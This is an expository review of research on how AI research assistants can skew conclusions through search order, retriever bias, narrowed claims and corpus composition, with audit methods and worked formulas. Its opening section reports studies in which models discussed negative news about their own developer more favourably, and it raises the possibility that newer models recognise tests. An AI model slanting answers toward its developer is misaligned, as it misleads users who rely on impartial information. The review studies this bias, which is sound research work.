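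In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They measured roughly how much more favourably a company's models discussed stories about that company than stories about the others, after allowing for how other models treated the same stories. Suppose a company's models score 0.60 on stories about that company and 0.50 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.55 and 0.50. The company's partiality is then 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

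On this scale, partiality was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no clear sign of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the first four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, or newer models could be better at recognising a test. The cause of the partiality is unknown. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or the effect might be a by-product of training on text by its employees.

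News stories about scandals are very different from research papers, and the bias does not appear in every task. *The Quiet Bundling* found that two coding agents did not rate their own company's code more favourably. A model could also favour its developer's papers for reasons unrelated to loyalty. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions familiarity as one explanation for why models rate their own writing highly. If a laboratory's researchers draft papers with their own model, that model could favour the papers for their style alone, even with the names removed.

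To test whether models favor their own developer's work, researchers could label the same abstract as coming from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a university, and ask models from each company how strong the evidence is. Comparing the answers would show whether each model favors its own developer or whether models from different companies favor the same laboratory.

Until someone runs such a test, hiding the names is a sensible precaution. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but they were labelled with the names of different models. On maths questions, Claude Code chose answers labelled as Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and answers labelled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each 25% of the time. On a second set of questions, asking the agents to load only the data needed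 for a fair assessment removed the effect of the labels for Claude Code but not for OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it for both.

An assistant could judge papers in the same way, with the authors, venue and company hidden, and then include these details in its answer. The user needs them because a company that evaluates its own model has an interest in the result.

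## How the order of search results shifts a research agent's conclusion

Even an assistant that weighs every document fairly can reach a one-sided conclusion if it has read a one-sided sample. This can easily happen to a research agent, an assistant that searches in several rounds. The agent sends a query, opens a result or two, writes its next query based on what it has read, and eventually stops. If the first document supports a claim, the agent may search for similar evidence, open more supportive results, and stop before it finds any contrary evidence.

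### How early documents steer a search

Agents seem to take search terms from what they have already found. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents had sent to an open search service. On average, 54% of the words that an agent added to a query had appeared in text from its earlier searches. Agents broadened a query in only 9% of steps and repeated nearly the same one in 32%. This doesn't prove that the earlier text caused the new wording, because any page on a subject contains many of the words an agent might have chosen anyway. *Harness-Search* (2026) similarly reports that several agents drifted back to the vocabulary of their first query.

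Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the effect of order directly. They generated questions about fictional people and events, each with a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents. The first page of results always held the same three documents: one for the right answer, one for a wrong answer and one neutral. Only the order of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents changed. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when its document came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth had too many missing responses to tell. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, order had no clear effect on nine of the ten models.

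The order of search results seems to affect both which documents an agent opens and what it concludes after reading them. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document containing the right answer, but it was wrong in 43% of the other 142. For this model, the order mainly affected what it read. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the trials in which it opened that document. The agents could take only three actions, enough for one search and two documents, so the effect would probably be smaller in a longer search.

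A user's guess can have a similar effect. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. The share of its searches that returned any contrary document fell by 55.5 points, so much of the drop in accuracy arose before the model had any contrary evidence to consider. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no clear effect.

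The evidence on when agents stop searching is more mixed. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) tested search agents trained by trial and error and found that they answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs, according to a summary in *DoGBench* (2026). Zhang, Wan and colleagues found the opposite fault in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026). When a search tool returned only irrelevant text, agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching until they ran out of steps. These results suggest that agents often stop for reasons unrelated to the evidence. That wastes effort or cuts a search short, but it should bias a conclusion less than stopping as soon as the evidence looks favourable.

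### The pool average and the reading average

To measure how far a search has strayed, one needs something to compare it with. A separate team, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, use a candidate pool that they fix before the search begins. Each document has a score from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). For N documents with scores y₁ to y_N,

pool average = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

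The reading average is the same calculation for only the documents the agent opened.

Suppose ten documents discuss whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, and they score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −0.6 and −1.0. The pool average is 0.1, close to neutral. If the search tool lists supportive documents first, the agent might read the four that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. Its reading average is then 0.55, and it would report fairly strong support. If the tool lists opposing documents first, the agent might read those scoring −1.0, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.4, for an average of −0.45. Xiao and colleagues call the gap between the two averages, here 1.0, ranking sensitivity.

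### Reweighting what the agent read

Their correction method starts with a prediction. Before the search, a statistical model predicts a score for every document in the pool, including those the agent will never open. The average of these predictions, m̄, is a first guess at the pool average. The search then reveals how wrong the predictions were for the documents the agent read. Some of these documents were likelier choices than others, so the method adjusts each error for the chance of observing it:

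raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (y − m) / (N × p × s)

The sum runs over the rounds of the search. In each round, y is the score of the document the agent read, m is its predicted score, p is the probability that the agent would select it, and s is the probability that the search would reach that round. K is the maximum number of rounds. If the agent chose at random, p would be 1/N and each prediction error would count once. The error for a document with half that chance counts twice, to make up for the searches in which the agent would have skipped it.

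In the example, suppose the model predicts 0.2 for all ten documents and the search always lasts four rounds, so s is 1. In each round, the agent has a 15% chance of selecting each of the five most supportive documents and a 5% chance of selecting each of the other five.

| Score of document read | Error (score − 0.2) | Chance of selection | Reweighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 15% | 0.53 |
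| 0.8 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 15% | 0.27 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 5% | −0.80 |

The reweighted errors average 0.10, so the raw estimate is 0.30. This is closer to the true value of 0.1 than the reading average of 0.55, but still 0.2 too high. Only the average over many such searches would equal the pool average.

One unlikely document can throw the raw estimate far off, especially in a short search. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep only part of the correction, which statisticians call shrinkage:

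final estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

They choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, using separate questions. With λ at 0.5, the example gives 0.25. Shrinkage makes the estimate vary less, but the final figure is no longer exactly right on average.

Even the raw estimate is right on average only if the auditor fixes the predictions before the search and records the probabilities that the search actually used. Every document must also have some chance of selection in every round, and every round must have some chance of taking place. The predictions don't have to be good, although poor ones make the estimate noisier.

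An ordinary search engine does not meet these conditions, because it returns the same top results each time and a document on the tenth page may have no chance of being picked. An auditor would have to replace it with a search tool that picks documents partly at random and records each document's chance of being picked. In a simulation that met the conditions, the raw correction reduced the gap between opposite rankings from 0.75 to 0.001.

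### Medical reviews and a public agent

The main test used 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. The scores showed whether a study had reported an increase or a decrease in an outcome, not how large or beneficial the change was. Two language models each searched for four rounds with the studies in three different orders: the original order, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first.

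In a second test, Xiao and colleagues replaced only the search tool in Open Deep Research, a public agent. The agent ran 216 searches on 36 debate topics, and the main results cover the first two documents it selected in each search. In the table, error is the average distance from the pool average.

| Estimate | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: ranking sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: ranking sensitivity |
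|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading average | 0.1743 | 0.2445 | 0.5727 | 0.5849 |
| Prediction alone | 0.2571 | 0 | 0.2404 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.1893 | 0.2626 | 0.3053 | 0.1492 |
| Full method | 0.1583 | 0.1481 | 0.2287 | 0.0746 |

On the medical questions, the full method reduced error by 9% and sensitivity to ranking by 39%. The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.016 on a scale two points wide. Without shrinkage, the correction did worse than no correction, probably because four documents are too few for the weights to even out.

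The reductions were much larger for the public agent, at 60% and 87%. The share of searches that put the evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral) also fell, from 49% to 31%. But prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, had nearly the same error as the full method, so most of the gain in accuracy came from having a reasonable first guess. An average of two documents is also a weak baseline.

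A longer test on debate topics, with up to ten rounds, gives better evidence for the reweighting itself. Xiao and colleagues calculated the estimates from the same searches with and without the selection probabilities. Using the probabilities reduced ranking sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.16 but barely changed the error (0.310 with them and 0.307 without). Reweighting seems to make a conclusion less dependent on order without making it more accurate. A much simpler method moved the reading average three quarters of the way towards the typical pool average for other questions. It had a lower error of 0.243 but was more sensitive to order.

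Comparing the full method with simple shrinkage across 28 settings supports the same interpretation. When the two methods had equal error, the full method was less sensitive to order in 10 settings, with no clear difference in the other 18. When they were equally sensitive to order, the full method had lower error in 3 settings and higher error in 10.

Reading more documents also helps. In the ten-round test, the error of the uncorrected reading average fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.41 after ten.

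### Correcting a conclusion and measuring a search policy

The documents the public agent read early in a search also changed its later queries. Xiao and colleagues ran its searches in pairs that began with the same query and the same random draws and differed only in how the tool ranked the documents. The agent's language model always gave the same response to the same input, so its queries could differ only after it had read something different. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 64% of pairs.

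The correction cannot be used to measure how much such changes matter. In the ten-document example, the documents the agent read averaged 0.55 under one order and −0.45 under the other, so order shifted the average by 1.0. A perfect correction would turn both averages into 0.1, and anyone who compared the corrected figures would conclude that order had made no difference.

Measuring the effect of a search policy (the way an agent chooses documents and decides when to stop) requires changing the policy and comparing the reading averages. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 searches on medical questions. Either the agent chose the documents or the experiment drew them at random, and either the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. For searches of ten rounds,

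selection effect = reading average with the agent's choices − reading average with random choices

The researchers repeated each search three times and measured how consistent the effects were, on a scale where 1 means that a question showed the same effect every time. The selection effect scored about 0.68 and the stopping effect only about 0.10, so the agents' choices shifted the evidence on a given question fairly consistently, while the effect of their stopping was mostly noise. As expected, differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the selection effect, at 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models.

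A single search is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of a commercial agent with an identical prompt. The typical overlap between two runs' citations was just over 0.01, roughly the overlap between two reports that each have 50 links and share one. The runs agreed somewhat more on which organisations and other entities to mention, with an overlap of about 0.12. Different sources can support the same conclusion, so these figures don't show that the agent's conclusions were unstable.

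A developer who wants the agent to read a fairer sample has to change the search itself. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, had agents list several possible directions, search each one separately and compare the evidence before answering. On questions with hard-to-find answers, this raised one model's accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the answer with the highest confidence reached 58.3%, so most of the benefit may come from searching more than once.

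Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In Xiao and Yu's tests with wrong suggestions from users, this instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Documents the search cannot reach

Reweighting cannot make up for a document that has no chance of selection, for example because it is behind a paywall. Xiao and colleagues then replace the single estimate with a range. If a share ρ of the pool is out of reach and the reachable documents average θ, the pool average must lie between

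(1 − ρ)θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ + ρ

The lower limit assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper limit assumes that they all score 1. The range is therefore 2ρ wide, or 0.6 if 30% of the documents are out of reach, however many of the others the agent reads. With a reachable average of 0.4, the pool average could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.58. The reachable documents would have to average more than about 0.43 to rule out a pool average of zero or below.

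This range is reliable but often too wide to be useful. In one simulation where only 3.6% of documents were reachable, the ranges contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but they covered about 1.93 units of a 2-unit scale and so excluded almost nothing. Narrowing the range would require some evidence about the unreachable documents, such as their abstracts.

### Biases in the ranking model

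Outside such experiments, search tools don't deliberately put supporting or opposing documents first. An encoder often determines the order, and its training can lead it to favour a document for reasons unrelated to the question.

One bias in retrieval models favours familiar answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight encoders pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. For a question about someone's citizenship, one sentence might name India, to which the encoder's underlying model assigned a high probability, and the other Bulgaria. An encoder that ranked sentences only by how directly they address the question would favour each about half the time. The encoders ranked the familiar answer higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of pairs. In a harder test, the sentence with the familiar answer was about something else, such as the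 person's place of birth, but it still ranked higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of pairs.

When a question has only one correct answer, favouring the familiar answer often helps, because it is likely to be true. But Avigad and colleagues found the same tendency on questions with several correct answers. They chose pairs in which the model already favoured one answer, so the percentages don't apply to searches in general. In alignment, an encoder with this bias might rank passages about a long-established remedy for sycophancy above equally relevant passages about a newer one. The agent's next queries could then be about the older remedy.

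Retrievers can also be biased towards machine-written text, as Xion and Nejdl observed in Contriever after training on the MS MARCO search questions. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 encoders on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured machine-written versions on every dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight had no consistent preference.

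Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training examples. In MS MARCO, relevant passages tend to have more predictable wording than the others, and so does machine-written text. An encoder can therefore learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But predictability alone explains little. Its correlation with the encoders' scores was only 0.02 to 0.03, and Xion and Nejdl found that encoders preferred the more predictable of two matching passages only about half the time. Other features of style probably contribute.

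Changing an encoder's training data can reverse its preference between human-written and machine-written passages. After Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written passages from another set of search questions, it ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 41.7% of test queries and a machine-written one first for 14.6%. After training on machine-written versions of the same passages, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Some other encoders changed less. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training passages closer in style to the relevant ones, and by removing the part of each vector that reflected the style difference.

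Because the recorded selection probabilities already reflect these biases, the correction method can offset them within a pool, but not if the same encoder helped choose the pool's documents.

### Why a fair sample can come from an unfair pool

Xiao and colleagues present the pool average as a target for an audit, not as the truth about a question or a summary of the whole web. The method can show that an agent's reading misrepresents the pool, but it doesn't test whether the pool is representative. In the muscle-disease literature, for example, no review article mentioned the contrary data. A pool assembled from the reviews' references would probably have contained mostly supportive papers, so accurately correcting an agent's conclusion to the pool average would have confirmed the false consensus. Detecting this kind of problem requires documents from outside the pool or a test that changes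 which documents are in it.

Even a complete pool can mislead if some documents repeat others. In the ten-document example, if the documents scoring 0.8 and 0.6 only restate the one scoring 1.0, removing them lowers the pool average from 0.1 to −0.05. The method lets an auditor give repeated or weak documents less weight, but the auditor has to identify them first.

An audit in alignment would also need a defensible score for each document. A trial that reports a significant increase is fairly easy to place on a scale from −1 to 1. A forum post may argue that a claim holds for current models but not for more capable ones, and also question the definition of deception. Two careful readers could reasonably give that post opposite scores.

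## Whether models narrow the range of claims and research ideas

An assistant can answer every question fairly and still leave its users, as a group, with a narrower range of ideas than they would have found on their own. If a thousand newcomers ask about deceptive AI and all receive the same four arguments, people may stop discussing a fifth, even though no answer is wrong. Hao and colleagues looked for narrowing in published papers, and researchers can also look for it in what models write.

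### Counting distinct claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims about the world 27 models make. Of their 155 topics, 30 were general, such as democracy, and most of the rest were people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered the same 200 prompts on every topic, with and without retrieval, producing 1.7 million answers.

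Another model split these answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million single claims. A smaller model then compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped two claims only if each implied the other. Similar wording would have been too loose a test, since the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its denial have a similarity score of 0.94.

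To score variety, Wright and colleagues used a measure that ecologists apply to species:

variety = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three make up 10% each, the score is 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the first one. An auditor can measure the diversity of sources the same way.

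Equal sample sizes would have understated the difference between repetitive and varied models, because it takes a larger sample to find a varied model's rare claims. The team therefore estimated what share of each model's range of claims its sample had captured, then trimmed the samples so that these shares were equal.

For comparison, they ran up to 40 Google results per topic through the same steps. The web pages scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so the pages were at least 18.7% more varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples were often less complete than the models' samples. Models released after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, may have narrowed the gap. In every family except Qwen, newer versions tended to make more varied claims than older ones, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against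 the fear that models' range of ideas is steadily shrinking.

Larger models produced a narrower range of claims, contrary to what many people would expect. Without retrieval, medium-sized models scored about 910, small ones 219 more and large ones 186 less. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same claims. Small models may also have scored higher because they make more mistakes. A false claim adds as much to the score as a true one, and the study did not check accuracy.

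### Why retrieval depends on the corpus

Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. General topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than topics from other countries. Across the 13 groups of topics, the gain had a correlation of 0.73 with the variety of the search results. The searches ran from the United States, which may have limited what they returned about some countries.

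Retrieved passages replace part of what a model would have said from memory. If the passages make many different claims, different answers can use different ones. If 20 passages restate one argument, every answer is likely to contain that argument, and the answers could vary less than they would without retrieval. An alignment assistant that searches only a forum may therefore gain little from retrieval on a question where most posts repeat a few well-known arguments.

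The correlation fits this explanation but rests on only 13 averages, and the team did not compare a narrow corpus with a broad one on the same topic using the same model. Part of the overall gain may also come from the team's retrieval method, which shuffled the order of the more relevant passages to vary what the models read. Many assistants return the same top passages each time.

The benefit could also shrink if models write more of the text that assistants retrieve. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting machine-written text in the collections that assistants search. Some encoders favour such text, which would make limiting it harder.

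Variety also depends on language. For eight of the countries, the team compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five countries and the local ones significantly more in none. A user who asks in English about Chinese safety research might similarly get mostly what English-language writers have said about it.

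### What AI agents propose to study

A model that knows many claims may still recommend the same few projects to everyone. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running on six models search a collection of papers that ended in 2025 and write proposals for new research. They then compared the research choices in these proposals with those in papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026.

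The four areas were machine-learning systems (ways to train and run models efficiently), code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether each human paper agreed with any of the five most similar proposals under each heading. Rare kinds of agreement counted for more:

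weight = −log₂(p)

where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading. In machine-learning systems, p was 28% for the problem and 4% for the approach, so a shared approach had a weight of 4.6 and a shared problem only 1.8.

The models' proposals reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited, where the human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another. This comparison favours the human papers because there were between 1,136 and 5,188 of them per area but only 300 proposals in each test, and because human researchers could read one another's work during 2026. To correct for the difference in numbers, Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The match improved only slowly as proposals were added and stayed well below the human level.

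Repetition among the proposals is better evidence of narrowness than a poor match with human papers, since the proposals could differ from human work in many directions. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team labelled the tasks and methods in 1,136 proposals on automated research from each of four conditions, and in the 1,136 human papers.

| Who wrote the documents | Different tasks | Ten commonest tasks, share of all task labels | Building benchmarks, share of all method labels |
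|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 200 | 44% | 7% |
| Agents with no assigned topic | 36 | 94% | 27% |
| Agents shown the field's commonest directions | 39 | 92% | 24% |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 78% | 22% |
| Agents with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 55% | 13% |

When the agents chose their own topics, they concentrated on a few tasks and often proposed a new benchmark. Telling them which directions were already common barely increased the variety of their proposals, while assigning topics increased it a lot. The variety measured with assigned topics is somewhat overstated because each of those proposals had more labels.

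The corpus alone does not explain this crowding. Among the 2025 papers on automated research, 11% built benchmarks and 22% used language-model agents. Yet the agents with no assigned topic used the benchmark label far more than any other method label. Equation discovery was the second most common task in those papers but was not among the three most common in any group of proposals. The preference for benchmarks may come from the model's training, or from instructions to propose a specific and falsifiable idea.

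Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers, without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that resembled a human paper and 26 points for those that didn't. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were mostly weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

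The 20-point gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Reviewers read the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written. The difference between 15 and 26 points is better evidence, because these problems affect both groups of proposals. However, each group had only 48 proposals.

### Checking the collection against surveys

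The results also depend on whether the collections contained the literature researchers were drawing on. Zhong and colleagues started each collection with 20 to 22 landmark papers, added papers that cited any of them, and then added papers cited by at least two of those citing papers. To check coverage, they took the reference lists of 16 published surveys, used a model to select the references that belonged to each collection's area, and counted how many were in the collection.

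| Area | Survey references in the area | Share in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems | 409 | 88.3% |
| Code generation | 718 | 92.9% |
| World models | 435 | 94.0% |
| Automated research | 457 | 79.0% |

For code generation, another collection, built by searching a large index for a keyword, held only 17.8% of the same references. Much of the work that researchers in an area build on does not use the area's name. A corpus built by searching for "AI alignment" could likewise miss older work on decision theory or economics.

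This is a useful check, but surveys also miss work. The collection can get a high score and still lack a line of work that neither the surveys nor the papers linked to the landmarks cite.

### Judging alignment proposals

*IdeaTaste* does not cover alignment. In *TASTE*, the closest test of priorities in alignment, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. The test kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

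Even on these clearer cases, other researchers' scores matched the preferred answer only an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. It matched on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, so it matched on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues suggest that on same-question pairs, models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question and too little on the proposal's value as research.

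A model with weak judgement might rely more on whatever its sources discuss most. The benchmark can't show whether this happens, because Baig and colleagues did not vary the sources.

### A simulated community with a shared adviser

Even good advice could do harm if everyone receives the same advice. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) explores this with a simulation of 100 researchers. Each researcher's theory and methods are represented by 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five others. For example, a statistical method might work well with one kind of data and badly with another. In each round, a researcher can copy a more successful colleague, ask the AI, or change one choice at random and keep the change if it helps.

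The AI advises on only four of the 20 choices. The shared version gives everyone the four choices made by one of the most successful researchers. The personalised version tries all 16 combinations of those choices and returns the best one for the researcher who asked.

With the shared AI, the community improved quickly at first but soon settled on a mediocre solution. Researchers' choices also became similar faster than in a community without AI. The AI advised researchers to copy four of the leader's choices, but these often suited the leader's other 16 choices and not the researcher's own. The researcher then rejected the advice and had wasted a turn.

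The personalised AI gave mixed results. When researchers consulted it at 25% of their opportunities, their community did best of all. At 75%, the community also settled early on an inferior solution, because after the AI had found the best four choices, further questions used up turns that researchers could have spent exploring. At that rate, the community did best when only half the researchers had the AI, because the other half kept exploring and their discoveries spread. On a harder problem, where each choice depended on ten others, frequent use of the personalised AI helped.

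A follow-up by three of the same researchers, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026), is more favourable to personalisation. The AI advised on ten of the 20 choices. Shared advice reduced variety in every setting, by 25% on average. It improved the final result only when those ten choices were largely independent of the other ten. Even then, it helped mainly when researchers used it moderately and could explore few choices themselves. Personalised advice helped across a much wider range of problems.

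Advice is safer in both simulations than in practice, because the researchers can tell at once whether a change is an improvement and the personalised AI has exact information about how well each option would work for them. Neither AI draws on a literature, so the simulations show only what shared advice might do, without any added effect from a lopsided corpus.

### Monocultures and warranted agreement

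These simulations grew out of an argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). The paper compares science to farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole field vulnerable to one disease. A monoculture of knowing arises when one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the others. AI tools suit questions that researchers can turn into numbers and predictions. Research on those questions becomes faster and cheaper, so more people do it, and questions that need context or interpretation get less attention.

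Messeri and Crockett point to an earlier example. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than observations of behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put online. They add that researchers may not notice the loss. With so many new findings, researchers can mistake the hypotheses that AI tools test well for all the hypotheses worth testing.

This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement. It would predict a pattern like the agents' preference for benchmarks in *IdeaTaste*, although a single model produced those figures.

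One reply is that agreement can be a sign of success. A model that gave 50 different dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall would score higher for variety than one that always gave the right date. In the follow-up simulation, Fazelpour and colleagues found that variety sometimes fell while results improved, because the shared advice had led people to a better solution. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends shared systems more generally, though it mainly discusses hiring. It argues that a single algorithm can combine many different ones and do at least as well as they did separately. By the same reasoning, one assistant that draws on many kinds of sources could be better than ten that each search one forum.

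The reply works well for factual claims when independent evidence supports the agreement. It did not hold for beta amyloid, where researchers agreed largely because they relied on the same few reviews.

When choosing research priorities, a field can benefit from variety even if everyone correctly agrees on the best option. Suppose two approaches to an alignment problem have independent chances of working, 60% for the first and 40% for the second. If every team takes the first approach, the field has a 60% chance of success. If half the teams are enough to test an approach properly, splitting them evenly between the two raises the chance that at least one works to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. An assistant that gives each user the best individual recommendation would miss this gain.

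### What would show that a corpus steers its users

To test whether an alignment assistant's corpus influences its recommendations, researchers could compare two versions of the assistant that differ only in the corpus's mix of topics. One corpus might have eight papers on interpretability for every paper on agent foundations, and the other the reverse, with the same total size and papers of similar quality. Both versions would receive the same open questions, such as what a newcomer should work on. If their recommendations followed the mix, the corpus would be influencing the advice. It would not be enough to find that one assistant often recommends the largest topic in its corpus, since the topic may be large because it is promising, or the model may have learned to favour it in training.

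To show that it also steers users, researchers would have to follow people over time. They could randomly assign newcomers to the two versions and record which projects each had started six months later. Many newcomers might ignore the advice, or choose whatever a supervisor or funder preferred.

None of these studies provides such evidence. Wright and colleagues come closest on claims. They found that more varied sources correlated with more varied answers, but they studied general knowledge and did not include users. Zhong and colleagues gave every agent in an area the same collection. Chen and colleagues did not vary the mix of papers that their alignment agents read, and their study did not include people choosing projects.

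## How to audit an alignment research assistant by changing its collection

The most direct way to find out whether a collection shapes an assistant's answers is to change the collection and ask the same questions again. But language models often answer differently the second time even when nothing has changed. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured both kinds of change using 400 factual questions from real search queries. A model answered each question without search, and then with access to one, three and all seven parts of a large web index. Each larger version of the index contained the smaller ones, and the model always received the eight top-ranked documents.

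Ning and Li asked every question twice at each size. A second model, which did not know which version an answer came from, judged whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. The measure was

excess change = agreement within each version − agreement between versions

Two answers from the same version agreed 89.1% of the time. An answer based on one part of the index agreed with an answer based on all seven parts 78.9% of the time, so changing the index reduced agreement by about 10 percentage points. Without repeated answers from the same version, Ning and Li would have concluded that the larger index changed 21% of the answers, about twice the real effect. Comparing exact wording would have been far more misleading, because 81% of answers differed between the two versions and 75% differed within the same version.

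By a stricter count, which requires the two answers from each index to agree, the model's answers with the small and large indexes contradicted each other on 40 of the 400 questions. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model answered the *Devastator* both times with one part of the index and the *Executor* both times with all seven.

Accuracy, the share of answers that matched the reference answer, fell only slightly, from 16.6% to 15.1%. Both figures are low partly because a longer answer containing the right name could fail the match. Of 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 lost a match and 34 gained one, so most of these changes cancelled out. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. In a separate test with 200 trivia questions, the excess change was only 2.1 points, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points.

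A developer who tracks only an accuracy score could therefore miss a change in what the assistant tells its users. But the questions were factual, all the answers came from one family of models, and Ning and Li added the parts of the index in only one order. Most answers also stayed the same between the small and large indexes, even though the two had on average only 1.2 of their eight retrieved documents in common, so counting an assistant's sources can't replace asking it the questions again.

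### Removing one kind of source

The parts of Ning and Li's index did not correspond to kinds of document, so the results can't show which kind mattered. An auditor can test this with source ablation, which means removing one kind of source from a corpus and measuring how the answers change.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested how removing sources from a collection of 380 billion words changed a small Llama model's scores on exam-style tests. The model averaged 52.2% with all 12 sources and 48.3% with no retrieval. Removing the maths sources lowered the average to 51.0%, while removing one set of academic papers raised it to 53.0%. Those papers had helped slightly when they were the only source. The model received only three passages per question, so in the full collection the papers probably displaced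 more useful text.

Nine of the 12 removals changed the average by less than half a point. Yet in a preliminary experiment, removing four of the least useful sources together lowered the score on a graduate-level science test by 1.8%. Sources can stand in for one another, so an audit that removes only one at a time may miss their influence. If a forum post and a preprint make the same argument, removing only one may change nothing.

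Lyu and colleagues did not compare these results with the effect of removing equal numbers of random documents. Their sources differed in size, so some of the changes could be due to the amount of text they removed rather than the kind of text.

A lack of change is also hard to interpret. In *RAD* (2025), which describes a medical diagnosis system, varying the number of knowledge sources moved the average score by no more than 0.2. The sources may have been interchangeable, or the system may have made little use of them.

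*MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that scientific groups can run on their own computers. The developers tested it on 50 questions that each depended on a single paper. When they removed those papers from its collection, accuracy with their main model fell from 54% to 4%, and the assistant declined to answer 92% of the questions. They had to switch off web access so that the assistant couldn't find the papers online. At one point they also discovered that a recently added search route still reached the removed papers, which invalidated the test until they fixed the route.

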